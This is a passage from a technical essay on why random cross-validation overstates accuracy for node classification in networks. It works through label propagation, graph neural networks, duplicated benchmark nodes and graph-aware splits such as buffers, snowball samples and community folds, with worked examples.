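The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Roberts and colleagues accept that random cross-validation may give fair estimates for a model that will predict only within the same places and times, or for the same individuals or groups. Their evidence for blocking comes from predicting for new landscapes or individuals. In one simulation, they generated a species' abundance on 100 separate landscapes of 2,500 cells each, trained a model on one landscape, and took its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random cross-validation gave too low an estimate, as the covariance formula predicts, because a cell in another landscape shares no local influences with the training cells. They also modelled where 43 elk in Alberta chose to go. The model looked excellent when every elk contributed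 to both training and test sets, and clearly worse when they held out whole elk.

Roberts and colleagues' argument is stronger when the aim is to learn which features matter. They describe a lizard that spread gradually through a chain of islands, so that neighbouring islands have similar populations. Climate also varies smoothly along the chain, so a model can use it as a stand-in for location even if climate doesn't affect the lizard. The model may predict well on the same islands, and a random split would measure this correctly, but the good score would not be evidence that climate affects the lizard or that the model would work on another archipelago. In a network, a feature that happens to differ between communities can stand in for community membership in the same way.

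### What has to stay the same

The covariance formula is exact only if the other parts of the error cancel. Without that assumption, the optimism for squared error is

optimism = [Var_use(y) − Var_test(y)] + [Var_use(ŷ) − Var_test(ŷ)] + [(E y − E ŷ)²_use − (E y − E ŷ)²_test] + 2 [Cov_test(y, ŷ) − Cov_use(y, ŷ)]

Changes in the labels can add to the bias or offset it. If labels in the new communities average 1 instead of 0, the community mean has an error of 2.6 and the optimism is 2 rather than 1. If the new labels still average 0 but have a variance of 0.5, the error is 1.1 and the optimism falls to 0.5. The covariance term is 1 in both cases, so adjusting a score by that term alone would correct too little in the first case and too much in the second.

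The predictions also often change in networks, because a node's links are part of the model's input. The example assumed that the model would use five unrelated training nodes to predict a node in a new community. A more cautious model might instead predict the overall mean for any node without labelled neighbours. Its error in new communities would be 1 and its optimism 0.4. The covariance term would still be 1, but the variance of the predictions would fall from 0.6 to 0, which would offset most of it. A newly published paper with references but no citations is a milder case of the same problem.

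Rabinowicz and Rosset assume that features and labels in the intended use have the same distribution as in the data. They leave other cases to further research, such as predictions for mountains and deep seas, where measurements are hard to take, and for times later than any in the data. They also ignore that cross-validation trains each model on slightly fewer cases than the final model will have, which usually makes the measured error slightly too high. For example, in a community with five labelled nodes, predicting each from the other four gives an error of 0.625, while predicting a new member from all five gives 0.6.

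Their analysis also assumes that each node's features are drawn independently, although linked nodes often have similar features. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, drop this assumption for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They let the features and the label noise have the same correlations across samples, and derive the error for large datasets with many features. A test point that is correlated with the training data always has a lower expected error than an uncorrelated one.

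If R is the share of the test point's variation that can be predicted from the training points, the measured error is about 1 − R times the error on an uncorrelated point. For five training nodes with a correlation of 0.5 with the test node and with one another, R is 5 × 0.5² / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 0.42. The measured error of a ridge regression tested in such communities would therefore be about 58 per cent of its error in new ones. Atanasov and colleagues found that this approximation worked very well in simulated time series, where the error rose steadily as the test point moved further into the future. Their theory assumes normally distributed data, although they expect it to hold more widely.

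## How label propagation, nearest neighbours and graph neural networks use training neighbours

A test score is optimistic when a method relies on training labels that are more similar to the test nodes' labels than to the labels it will predict in actual use. Neighbour voting and label propagation use training labels directly, by averaging those nearby. Nearest-neighbour methods use the labels of training nodes with similar features, and graph neural networks use training labels through the weights they learn. How much each method's score is inflated depends on how many training nodes lie near the test nodes.

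### How often a test node has a labelled neighbour

Cora and PubMed, another benchmark citation network, average between four and five links per node. About 80 per cent of the links in each join papers on the same topic, according to *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021). By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − r)^d, a test node with four links has a 99.8 per cent chance of having at least one labelled neighbour when the training share r is 0.8. When r is 0.05, the chance is about 19 per cent.

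The lower figure is close to the usual experiment on Cora, which uses 20 labelled papers for each of seven topics, or about 5 per cent of the network. But it understates what many methods can use, because they reach beyond direct neighbours. If every node has four links and the paths between nodes form no loops, 16 nodes lie within two links of a test node and 52 within three. With 5 per cent of nodes labelled, the chance of finding at least one label is 56 per cent within two links and 93 per cent within three. In real networks, loops lower these chances and hubs raise them.

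Labels can also be too sparse for a method that depends on them. *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* (2026) describes Acacia-315M, a model trained on the links of the web and applied to other networks without further training. To classify a node, it takes up to 128 nodes around it, together with any training labels they have, and picks one of those labels. It failed on PubMed, where only 60 of the 19,717 papers had labels. Many of the neighbourhoods contained no labels, or none of the correct class, so the model could not have classified those nodes correctly.

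### Voting among neighbours

The simplest method in the comparison by Macskassy and Provost is a weighted vote. Each unlabelled node starts with the class proportions of the training set as its estimate. The method then replaces the estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates:

P(node i is in class c) = (1/Z) Σ w_ij P(node j is in class c)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, w_ij is the weight of the link between them, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method treats known labels as certain. It repeats the averaging because unlabelled neighbours influence one another. Accuracy often settled within 20 rounds.

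In the earlier example of two equally common classes, linked nodes share a class 80 per cent of the time, so copying one neighbour's label is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A vote of three neighbours is wrong if two or three of them have the other label. If their labels are independent given the test node's own label, this happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Labels from an unrelated region of the network carry no information about the test node's label, so a vote of any number of them is wrong 50 per cent of the time.

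| Prediction | Error with labelled neighbours | Error with labels from an unrelated region | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 20.0% | 50% | 30.0 points |
| Vote of three | 10.4% | 50% | 39.6 points |
| Vote of five | 5.8% | 50% | 44.2 points |

The 30 points for copying one neighbour match the covariance formula, which gave 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. For the vote of three, label and prediction are both 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.896 = 0.448, so their covariance is 0.448 − 0.25 = 0.198, and twice that is 0.396. Using more neighbours makes the method better at filling in missing labels, but it also makes the test score more misleading as a guide to performance in an unrelated region.

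The labels of a node's neighbours are rarely independent in practice, since the neighbours are often linked to one another. If three neighbours always had the same label, a vote among them would be no better than copying one of them. The gain from using neighbours is also smaller when fewer nodes are labelled. On nodes with four links, a method that copies a labelled neighbour if there is one and otherwise guesses has an error of 20 per cent when 80 per cent of the nodes are labelled, but 44 per cent when 5 per cent are.

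### Label propagation

Label propagation extends the vote to labels several links away. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, gives the procedure for a network with link weights w_ij. Let P_ij be the weight of the link from i to j divided by the total weight of i's links, and let f hold each node's score for each class. The steps are:

1. Replace each node's scores with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, f ← Pf.
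2. Reset the labelled nodes to their known labels.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

The second step is called clamping. Without it, the known labels would fade as the averaging went on.

In the earlier example, a single link joins two triangles, one with three nodes of class A and the other with three of class B. If the training set contains one node from each triangle, neither of them an end of the joining link, the other four nodes are unlabelled and start with a score of 0.5 for class A. After one round, the unlabelled A node with no link to the other triangle has a score of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the A node at the end of the joining link has (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67. The scores settle at 6/7 and 5/7, so the method classifies both nodes correctly, with less confidence for the one at the border.

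The final scores do not depend on the starting values and can be computed directly:

f_U = (I − P_UU)⁻¹ P_UL Y_L

Here Y_L holds the known labels, P_UU is the part of P that connects unlabelled nodes to one another, and P_UL is the part that connects them to labelled ones. Each prediction is therefore a weighted average of training labels. For the A node on the border, the weights are 5/7 for the training label in its own triangle and 2/7 for the other. The weights depend only on the links, not on the labels, so the formula for the optimism of weighted sums applies unchanged.

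Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) interpret the weights as probabilities in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. If a walker starts at an unlabelled node and repeatedly follows a random link, the weight of a training label is the chance that the walker reaches that label's node before any other labelled node. Macskassy and Provost apply the idea to telephone fraud, where an account's score is the chance that a walker starting there reaches a known fraudulent account before a known legitimate one. Nearby labels get most of the weight, which makes the method accurate under a random split.

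The formula works only if every connected part of the network contains a labelled node. In a part without one, the walker never reaches a label, so the method needs another rule, such as predicting the most common class. Some versions also skip the clamping. The baseline in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), a study of language models on networks, sets unknown labels to zero and averages ten times, so a node more than ten links from any label gets a score of zero for every class.

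Zhu and colleagues found that the scores can be badly balanced between classes. When they separated handwritten 1s from 2s, assigning each image to the class with the higher score put most images in one class. Rescaling the scores to match the class proportions among the labelled images greatly improved accuracy. This correction also assumes that the classes have the same proportions in use as in the training set.

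Label propagation ignores features, but analysts can combine it with a model that uses them. The best-known combination is Correct and Smooth, from *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020). A simple model first predicts every node's label from its features. The method then corrects these predictions by spreading the model's errors on the training nodes along the links, and smooths the corrected predictions with a second round of propagation. The correction relies on neighbours sharing influences that their features do not record, and it can help only near training nodes, whose errors reflect those influences.

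### Nearest neighbours and the choice of settings

The k-nearest-neighbours method needs no links. It finds the k training nodes whose features are closest to those of the test node and takes a vote among their labels. An analyst can also apply it to node embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the links so that nodes close together in the network get similar numbers. The closest training nodes are then mostly from the same part of the network, and the method works much like a vote among network neighbours.

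With ordinary features, a random split can still favour predictions that rely on one or two very similar training nodes. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the data fall into groups, such as posts by the same author. Under a random split, the training node closest to a test node comes from the same group and has the same label 90 per cent of the time. The next closest come from other groups and have the same label 60 per cent of the time, because the features carry some information that holds everywhere. In a new group, all k neighbours come from other groups. If the votes are independent given the test node's label, the errors are:

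| Neighbours in the vote | Error under a random split | Error in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 19.7% | 26.7% |

An analyst who used a random split to choose among these settings would pick k = 1. That setting has the lowest error on further nodes from the same groups but the highest on new groups, where using k = 9 instead would cut the error by a third.

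The same can happen with any setting that controls how local a prediction is. When label propagation weights links by feature similarity, a length scale sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Zhu and colleagues note that as the length scale approaches zero, the method reduces to copying the label of the nearest labelled example, which they expect to work well only if the classes are extremely well separated. But if each test node has a near-copy in the training set, a short length scale will score well on a random split even when the classes overlap. A flexible model with little smoothing benefits in the same way, because it can learn a separate answer for each community in the training data.

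### Graph neural networks

Each layer of a graph neural network combines a node's current representation with those of its neighbours (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*). After two layers, a node's representation depends on the features of every node within two links. Training adjusts the layers' weights so that the predictions match the labels of the training nodes.

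Training neighbours' labels influence the predictions of most graph neural networks without being looked up at prediction time, because linked nodes have overlapping neighbourhoods and so get similar representations. Suppose every node has four neighbours, the links form no loops, and the features are independent noise. A layer that takes a plain average of each node and its neighbours averages five nodes. Two linked nodes have two of those five in common, themselves and each other, so their averages have a correlation of 2/5. After a second layer the correlation is 32/53, or about 0.60, and only nodes more than four links apart then have unrelated representations.

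Averaging features over neighbours can improve predictions in a way that carries over to other networks. When a paper's abstract leaves its topic unclear, the abstracts of the papers it cites can help to settle it, in any part of the citation network. But a flexible graph neural network can also learn to associate an unusual mix of words around one training paper with that paper's label. The paper's neighbours have much of the same mix, so the model labels them correctly too. This association won't help with papers in a new field, which will have other mixes. Both kinds of learning raise accuracy on a random split, so a random split can't separate them.

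Measurements within single networks fit this account. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy tends to fall as test nodes lie more links away from the training set. However, remote nodes could be harder to predict for other reasons, such as having few links. *On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) partly addresses this objection by repeatedly drawing five training nodes per class from the same network. Draws that happened to lie closer to the remaining nodes gave better test accuracy, even though the network and its hard-to-predict nodes were the same each time.

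### Features that identify a group

As the Black Friday purchases showed, a model that ignores links can also gain if a feature reveals which group a case belongs to. In an example from Zhu's thesis, the task was to recognise which of ten people appeared in each of 5,254 webcam images, taken over four months in a lounge at Carnegie Mellon University. The colours in an image depend largely on the person's clothes, so they identify people well within a day but poorly on later days. Zhu therefore took the labelled images only from the first day on which each person appeared, and tested on the rest of that day's images and all later ones. He also linked images by colour only if they were less than half a day apart. He notes that the task would have been easier if he had drawn the labelled images from all days. A model using only colours could then have matched many test images to a labelled one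 of the same person in the same clothes.

In text, quotations and signatures can play the same role as clothes. Zhu looked up the posts most similar to one message about computer monitors in a collection of newsgroup discussions. Several quoted the message or were quoted in it, and another was about a different subject but contained the same author's signature. A classifier trained on a random sample of posts can learn that this signature goes with a particular newsgroup. It will then do well on the author's other posts, but the signature won't help it classify posts by new authors.

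Identifiers are the clearest example of features that are informative within one network but not in another. Macskassy and Provost point out that the identity of a particular contact can be informative in itself, as when a suspect has repeatedly met a known terrorist leader. Fraud investigators use telephone numbers in this way. Such features are useful as long as the same contacts keep appearing, but they mean nothing in another country's telephone network.

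### Duplicated nodes

The extreme case is a test node with an exact copy in the training set. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues found many such copies in Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia articles that had become standard tests for low homophily. The task is to predict which of five bands an article's monthly traffic falls into. In Chameleon, 92 nodes had a recorded traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Since traffic ranges up to about 850,000, this can't be a coincidence. The researchers suspect that each group of copies contains one real article and that the rest should not be there.

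By their count, copies made up 2,978 of the 5,201 nodes in Squirrel and 1,387 of the 2,277 in Chameleon. A random split spreads each group of copies across the training and test sets. If half of the nodes are in training, the chance that a member of the group of 92 has no copy in the training set is 1 in 2⁹¹. A model can then predict a test node's label by matching it to a training node with the same list of neighbours, even where the copies' other features differ. GraphSAGE correctly classified 52 per cent of the copies in Squirrel and 35 per cent of the other nodes. In Chameleon the figures were 75 and 46 per cent.

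Platonov and colleagues then removed the copies and retested 17 models. The table gives the accuracy of four, with their rank among the 17 in brackets. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a general-purpose model, and the other three came from research on networks with low homophily.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, copies removed | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
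| FSGNN | 68.9% (1) | 35.9% (10) | 77.9% (1) | 40.6% (4) |
| GloGNN | 61.2% (3) | 35.1% (14) | 70.0% (3) | 25.9% (17) |
| FAGCN | 47.6% (4) | 41.1% (1) | 64.2% (5) | 41.9% (1) |
| GCN | 39.1% (6) | 39.5% (2) | 50.2% (10) | 40.9% (3) |

Having less than half as much data does not explain the fall in accuracy on Squirrel, because a plain neural network that ignores links improved from 33.9 to 36.6 per cent. How far a model's accuracy fell depended on how well it could match lists of neighbours. When the researchers gave the same plain network each node's row of links as extra features, it scored 65.5 per cent on the original Squirrel, the second-best result, but 38.4 per cent once the copies were removed. The original ranking mostly reflected how well models found copies, which would not help with a newly written article.

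The original versions are still in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, a paper from 2026, cites the finding about copies but reports results on the original datasets in its main table and on the filtered ones in an appendix. Which model came first again depended on the version. An earlier model called GREAD did best on the originals, with 58.2 per cent on Squirrel and 70.5 on Chameleon, while the paper's own model beat every competitor on the filtered versions.

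Newer benchmarks try to avoid such problems through their choice of data. Platonov and colleagues required their replacement datasets to have low adjusted homophily, varied sources, enough nodes for stable results and a clear advantage for models that use the links. Standard graph neural networks almost always beat the specialised ones on these datasets. The GraphLand collection by Bazhenov and colleagues includes only networks with at least 10,000 nodes, because scores on small networks are noisy. Texas, an older benchmark, has 183 nodes and one class with a single member. GraphLand also offers random splits with either 10 or 50 per cent of nodes in training, and splits by time for networks that grow. Large datasets can also contain copies, so it is worth searching any dataset for test nodes that share a label and a list of neighbours with a training node.

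### When the labels will be there in use

Using neighbours' labels is sound if the labels will be available when the model makes its predictions, as they are for the fraud investigator Macskassy and Provost describe. An account that calls the same numbers as a known fraudulent account is suspicious, and Macskassy and Provost report that such links often give alarms with reasonable coverage and very few false positives.

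A random split can also supply labels that nobody had yet recorded when the prediction was due, as with the film receipts. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Dwivedi and Gust (2026) avoided this by letting Correct and Smooth use only labels observed before each prediction date. They worked with RelBench, a set of prediction tasks on linked database tables, such as forecasting which customers will stop buying. RelBench splits the data by time.

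On eight classification tasks, a model that used only the customer's or product's own features reached an average area under the ROC curve of 55.95 (guessing scores 50). Averaging in the features of linked records raised it to 73.65, and adding past labels raised it further to 74.16. On four other tasks, past labels added only 0.02 points. For numeric targets, tuning on the validation data left the label step with almost no effect. A validation set that resembles the intended use can show that neighbours' labels add little. But Nguyen and colleagues had to construct their own links between customers to pass labels along, and better links might have given a larger gain.

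A mismatch between training and test in the share of known labels can harm the model itself as well as its score. Neville and Jensen's *Bias/Variance Analysis for Relational Domains* trained three relational models on synthetic networks of 250 nodes in which every neighbour's label was known, then applied them to networks with 0, 30 or 60 per cent of the labels known. In densely linked networks with few known labels, one type of model tended to settle on extreme predictions, labelling whole regions positive and others negative. Neville and Jensen suggest that it had learned to rely too heavily on neighbours' labels, because during training these were always true labels rather than predictions.

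### Plain propagation as a baseline

If much of a score comes from similar neighbours, a method that only averages over neighbours should score almost as well. Macskassy and Provost recommended this comparison in 2007, after finding that most studies compared complex network models only with methods that ignored the links. Even on the network where links helped least, the simple methods made 30 to 40 per cent fewer errors than always guessing the most common class.

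Recent comparisons support the advice. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, studied graph neural networks that first train on features and links without labels. A simple classifier then learns from their representations. On Cora, the classifier's accuracy was 60.2 per cent using the papers' words alone, 73.2 using the network before training, and 80.1 on average across eight ways of pretraining it. Averaging each paper's words with those of its neighbours twice, which requires no network training, gave 82.0. This fixed averaging beat the pretrained average on all six datasets in the main comparison, although the difference on PubMed could be due to chance.

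Pretraining did better in some conditions. When Copetti and colleagues tuned each method and picked one by its validation score, the chosen method beat fixed averaging by about 1.7 points on Cora and PubMed. With only one labelled paper per topic, pretraining led by 8.7 points on Cora. On Roman-empire, a network in which linked nodes tend to have different labels, averaging cut accuracy from 64.5 to 44.8 per cent.

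The margins are also often small for methods built on large language models. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared the best language-model result on each of 24 tasks from three recent studies with baselines that need little computation, using the same splits. A classifier that used only word counts trailed by a median of 5.5 points, and adding Correct and Smooth reduced the gap to 2.3. On a network of computer products, the word counts gave 65.3 per cent, Correct and Smooth 88.0 and the best language-model method 89.5, so nearly all of the improvement came from the links. But the language-model results were significantly better than Correct and Smooth on 12 of the 22 tasks where significance could be tested, and significantly worse on one. On a network from Reddit, they led by about 11 points.

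Podstawski also read the code for several methods and found that a training step in one, GNN-as-Judge, used the true labels of nodes from the test pool. It is unclear whether the published scores came from that code. Such a mistake matters more in a network than in a table of unrelated cases, because the extra labels also help predict the labels of neighbouring nodes.

A baseline can use the same nearby training nodes as the model it is compared with, so both scores can be optimistic by a similar amount. If the scores are close, the more elaborate model adds little for nodes with such neighbours. Even a large gap doesn't show that the model will do better than the baseline in a new region, since it may only be better at using nearby training nodes.

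## Splits that keep neighbours on the same side

To measure how well a model predicts nodes that have no labelled neighbours, an analyst needs a graph-aware split, which uses the links to control how close test nodes are to training nodes. The two triangles from earlier show what can go wrong without one. One triangle has nodes A1, A2 and A3, the other has nodes B1, B2 and B3, and a link joins A3 to B3. If A1 and B1 form the test set, four of the seven links run between training and test nodes. Both neighbours of A1 are labelled A and both neighbours of B1 are labelled B, so label propagation predicts both test nodes correctly. It does the same for all 15 ways of holding out two of the six nodes.

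Holding out the whole B triangle cuts only one link, but it leaves no B in the training set. The B nodes can receive a label only from the A node at the other end of that link, so every prediction is wrong and the measured error is 100 per cent. If the model is meant for new triangles that have no links to the old ones and are equally likely to be A or B, then even a model trained on all six nodes could only guess, and it would be wrong half the time. For that use, holding out a triangle overstates the error by 50 points, as much as scattering the test nodes understates it.

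### Subgraph sampling

Jensen and Neville proposed a remedy in 2002 for data in which cases connect through shared objects, as films do through studios. Each case has a subgraph, which consists of the case and the linked objects that a model may use to predict its label. The analyst starts with the list of cases and the number of samples wanted, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Put the cases in random order.
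2. Take the next case and pick one of the samples at random.
3. If none of the objects in the case's subgraph is already in another sample, add the case and its objects to the chosen sample. Otherwise discard the case.
4. Repeat until no cases are left.

The resulting samples share no objects, so any of them can serve as the test set for a model trained on the others.

The drawback is the number of discarded cases. Jensen and Neville's film data had 1,383 films from 128 studios. With two samples separated only by studio, the procedure always keeps the first film from each studio. Each of the other 1,255 has an even chance of being assigned to the sample that doesn't hold its studio, so the procedure discards about 627 films, or 45 per cent. Sending each film to the sample that already holds its studio would avoid this loss, but sample sizes would then depend on a few large studios. Adding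 directors and actors makes this worse, because a film may share its studio with one sample and its lead actor with another. Körner and Wrobel's method, described earlier, generalises this procedure.

When the cases are the nodes of a single network, the natural subgraph is a node with its neighbours. If A1 goes into training and B1 into the test set, A1's subgraph adds A2 and A3 to training, and B1's adds B2 and B3 to the test set. But A3's subgraph includes B3, which is now in the test set, so the procedure discards A3, and B3 for the same reason. At most A1 and A2 remain for training and B1 and B2 for testing. No edge now joins the two sides, but class B is still missing from training. In a large connected network, the procedure discards nodes in this way at every boundary between samples.

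### Snowball sampling

A snowball sample starts from a set of seed nodes. Each round adds neighbours of the nodes reached in the previous round, until the sample reaches a target size. The analyst chooses the seeds and the target size, and often caps the number of neighbours followed from each node. The sample can serve as either the training set or the test set, with the remaining nodes forming the other.

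*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) compares training sets drawn by snowball sampling with random ones of the same size. Each snowball started from ten random nodes per class and added up to three neighbours of each node. The training graph contained no test nodes and no links to them. The table gives the average number of links per node when the training set holds 10 per cent of the network.

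| Training graph | Cora | PubMed | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.79 |
| Snowball | 1.68 | 2.55 | 1.93 |
| Full network | 3.90 | 4.50 | 27.55 |

A random sample keeps a link only if it includes both ends, so a training node keeps about a tenth of its links. A Cora paper with four links has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of losing all of them. A graph neural network trained on this sample rarely combines neighbours during training, while the graph of the other 90 per cent of papers still has about 3.5 links per node. The snowball sample preserves more links in the two citation networks. In Chameleon, where the average article has more than 27 links, the cap of three discards so many that the random sample is denser than the snowball sample.

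A snowball training sample also contains too many well-connected nodes, because they are easier to reach by following links, and it tends to stay in the regions around its seeds. Khosla found that the gap between training and test accuracy was usually larger with snowballs than with random draws, although there were exceptions at the 10 per cent size. Ahmed, Neville and Kompella (2012) point out in *Network Sampling Designs for Relational Classification* that nodes from the last round of a snowball lack many of their neighbours.

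How well a snowball separates training and test nodes depends on its seeds. On Cora, 70 seeds, ten for each of seven topics, grow into a training set of 271 papers. These form clumps of about four papers scattered over the network, so many test papers will cite or be cited by a training paper. Growing a test region from a single seed isolates its inner nodes much better, but the region may have few classes or unusual class proportions. Ahmed and colleagues measured this kind of distortion for forest-fire sampling, a relative of the snowball that follows a random number of links from each node. The sample's class proportions were furthest from those of the full network when it contained 10 per cent of the network.

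Ahmed and colleagues mainly studied an earlier stage, when researchers collect a dataset from a much larger network such as Facebook. They took samples of different sizes from Cora, Citeseer (another citation network) and a Facebook network, and scored the weighted vote among neighbours on each. With 10 per cent of labels known, samples of 10 to 30 per cent of either citation network gave scores that were too low under all four sampling methods. Sampling nodes or links at random gave reasonable approximations only when the sample covered at least half of the network. A score can therefore be pessimistic because collecting the data removed links that the method needs.

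An analyst also has to decide which links the model may use at prediction time. Khosla tested the same trained models on the same nodes using only the links within each side of the split, all links in the network, or no links. On Cora, restoring the links between training and test papers raised test accuracy. Because two studies with identical training and test nodes can report different errors, a description of a split is incomplete unless it states which links the model could use.

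### Folds made of whole communities

A community is a group of nodes with many links inside it and few to the rest of the network. Making each fold out of whole communities keeps most neighbours together without discarding any nodes. The inputs are the network, the labels and the number of folds k, and the steps are:

1. Divide the network into communities.
2. Sort the communities by size and, starting with the largest, put each one in the fold that is furthest below its target size and class counts.
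3. Run cross-validation with these folds.

Common tools for the first step are the Louvain method, which looks for communities with high modularity, and METIS, which divides a network into parts of nearly equal size while cutting few links. Modularity is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected by chance. It equals the numerator of adjusted homophily with communities in place of labels. Treating the two triangles as communities gives a modularity of 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36. Moving A3 into the other community lowers it to 0.12.

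The most serious failure, as in the triangles, is that leaving out a community can remove much or all of a class from training, because communities in a homophilous network tend to resemble classes. A class with members in at least two folds is always present in training. For every test fold to contain the class, it needs members in at least k communities, where k is the number of folds. Small classes often have members in fewer. The analyst can then use fewer folds, divide a large community despite the extra links between the training and test sides, or score the class separately.

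Unequal class proportions can distort the measured error even when every class remains in the training set. Suppose a network has ten communities of equal size, five of class A and five of class B, and the features carry no information. A model that predicts the most common training class would be wrong half the time in a new community. If one community is left out at a time, testing on an A community leaves four A and five B communities for training, so the model predicts B. When the test community is B, the model predicts A. The measured error is 100 per cent. Leaving out one A and one B community together in each of five folds gives an error of 50 per cent. The effect would be smaller for a model with useful features, but the split would still push its predictions towards the wrong class.

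Some networks have no clear communities, so any division cuts many links. Others have only a few large communities, so the score depends on how typical each one is. Even when communities are clear, nodes at their edges still have neighbours in other folds. *Correcting evaluation bias of relational classifiers with network cross validation* is about a different problem, the effect of dependence between nodes on comparisons of classifiers.

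### A buffer around the test set

An analyst can keep test nodes at a minimum distance from the training data by removing a buffer, which consists of all nodes within a chosen radius of b links of the test set. To find the buffer, the analyst follows links outwards from all the test nodes at once for b steps and marks every node reached. Taking the marked nodes out of the training set leaves only training nodes that are more than b links from every test node.

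Removing a node from training can mean hiding its label or deleting the node. If only the label is hidden, a method such as label propagation can still carry labels across the buffer from further away, though each label gets less weight. This is appropriate when the real task also has a band of unlabelled nodes around the region to be predicted. If that region will be disconnected from the labelled nodes, the buffer nodes must be deleted.

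On the two triangles, a buffer of one link around A1 and B1 removes all four remaining nodes, which leaves nothing to train on. Larger networks can come close to this. If every node has d links and there are no loops, the number of nodes within two links of a given node, counting the node itself, is

1 + d + d(d − 1) = 1 + d²

In a network where every node has degree d and there are no short cycles, 1 + d² nodes lie within two links of any node, counting the node itself. This is 17 nodes at degree 4 and 101 at degree 10. Within three links, the counts are 53 and 911. Suppose the test nodes are a random share t of the network, and a node stays in the training set only if neither it nor any node within two links is a test node. The probability that a node stays is then (1 − t) raised to the power 1 + d². A test set of 5 per cent leaves 42 per cent of the nodes for training at degree 4 and 0.6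 per cent at degree 10. With a test set of 20 per cent, only about 2 per cent remain even at degree 4.

Simulations show the same collapse in the amount of training data. Cao and Leung (2025), in *Neighborhood Stability in Double/Debiased Machine Learning with Dependent Data*, studied cross-fitting, a technique for estimating treatment effects that trains a model on one part of the data and applies it to another. The two parts need to be independent, so they followed an existing rule for networks that sets a buffer of two links, dropping every training unit that is linked to a unit in the evaluation fold or shares a neighbour with one. In random networks of 500 units with an average degree of 3, using five folds left an average of 74 units for training. The average fell below one at degree 8, and was two with two folds at degree 5.

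The collapse can be calculated in advance. For random links with average degree c and an evaluation share t, the share of units left for training is approximately

(1 − t) × exp(−c [1 − (1 − t) e^(−ct)])

For Cao and Leung's three cases with 500 units, this gives 74.3, 0.5 and 2.1 units, compared with averages of 74.1, 0.5 and 2.0 in the simulations. The share does not depend on network size, so collecting more data of the same kind adds training units but does not raise it. In the simulated networks of 2,000 units, the three averages were 297, 1.9 and 8.3.

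The remaining units also tend to have few links, because such units are less likely to be near the evaluation fold. In the case that leaves 74 units, the same calculation implies that 27 per cent of them have no links, compared with 5 per cent in the whole network. The model would therefore learn mostly from poorly connected units and then have to predict well-connected ones.

Cao and Leung conclude that training on all the data can be better if the learning method is stable, meaning that its predictions hardly change when fresh data replace a whole neighbourhood. They prove that this works for their estimation problem if dependence also fades quickly relative to how fast neighbourhoods grow. In a loop-free network of degree 4, where each step outwards reaches three times as many new nodes, their sufficient condition would require dependence to fall more than ninefold per link. Their result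 concerns treatment effects and does not give a test score. But it agrees with the covariance formula, since a method that puts little total weight on the training labels around a node gains little from them. Label propagation and one-nearest-neighbour prediction are very unstable in this sense.

### When a buffer is affordable

How much data a buffer removes depends heavily on the network. In the H&M product network of Bazhenov and colleagues, products are only 2.45 links apart on average. A one-link buffer around a random 5 per cent of products would remove about nine in ten of the products with the median 45 links, and a two-link buffer would remove nearly everything. On the smaller of the two road networks, segments are about 127 links apart on average and typically have four links, so a buffer can be several links wide and still remove only a small part of the network.

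The number of training nodes lost to a buffer also depends on whether the test nodes are close together. In a square grid of 240 by 240 nodes, about as many as the smaller road network has, a two-link buffer around 2,500 randomly scattered test nodes removes about 22,700 nodes from training. If the 2,500 test nodes instead form a 50 by 50 block, the buffer removes only 404. On networks like this, analysts can combine a compact test region with a buffer and lose few training nodes. The product network has hardly any compact regions because its distances are so short.

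The buffer's radius should depend on how far the unexplained similarity extends. In the Chicago event data, the correlation had almost disappeared at five links, which suggests a radius of four. If every node has four neighbours and the network has no loops, this buffer covers 161 nodes per test node. It also keeps the inputs of training and test nodes separate in a two-layer graph neural network. But overlapping features are acceptable if the model will also have them when it is used, and a buffer large enough to remove all overlap may make the test too hard.

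If a graph contains duplicated nodes, the buffer around test nodes needs a radius of at least two links. The copies in Squirrel and Chameleon have the same neighbours, so any two copies are at most two links apart, but they are not necessarily linked to each other. A buffer of one link could leave an exact copy of a test article in the training set.

Adding a buffer can raise test error because it removes training nodes near the test set or because it leaves less training data. To separate these effects, an analyst can train a second model after removing the same number of training nodes at random. If its error rises as much, the smaller training set explains the increase. The comparison is better if the randomly removed nodes match the degrees of those in the buffer, since buffers tend to remove well-connected nodes.

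### Splitting by optimisation

Instead of growing a region or looking for communities, an analyst can state what a good split is and have a program search for it. The inputs are a similarity s_ij for each pair of nodes, the desired size of each side, and the permitted class proportions. The program looks for the assignment that minimises the total similarity across the split,

Σ s_ij over all pairs with i in training and j in test

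while respecting the limits on sizes and classes. If s_ij is 1 for linked nodes and 0 for all others, the total is simply the number of links cut.

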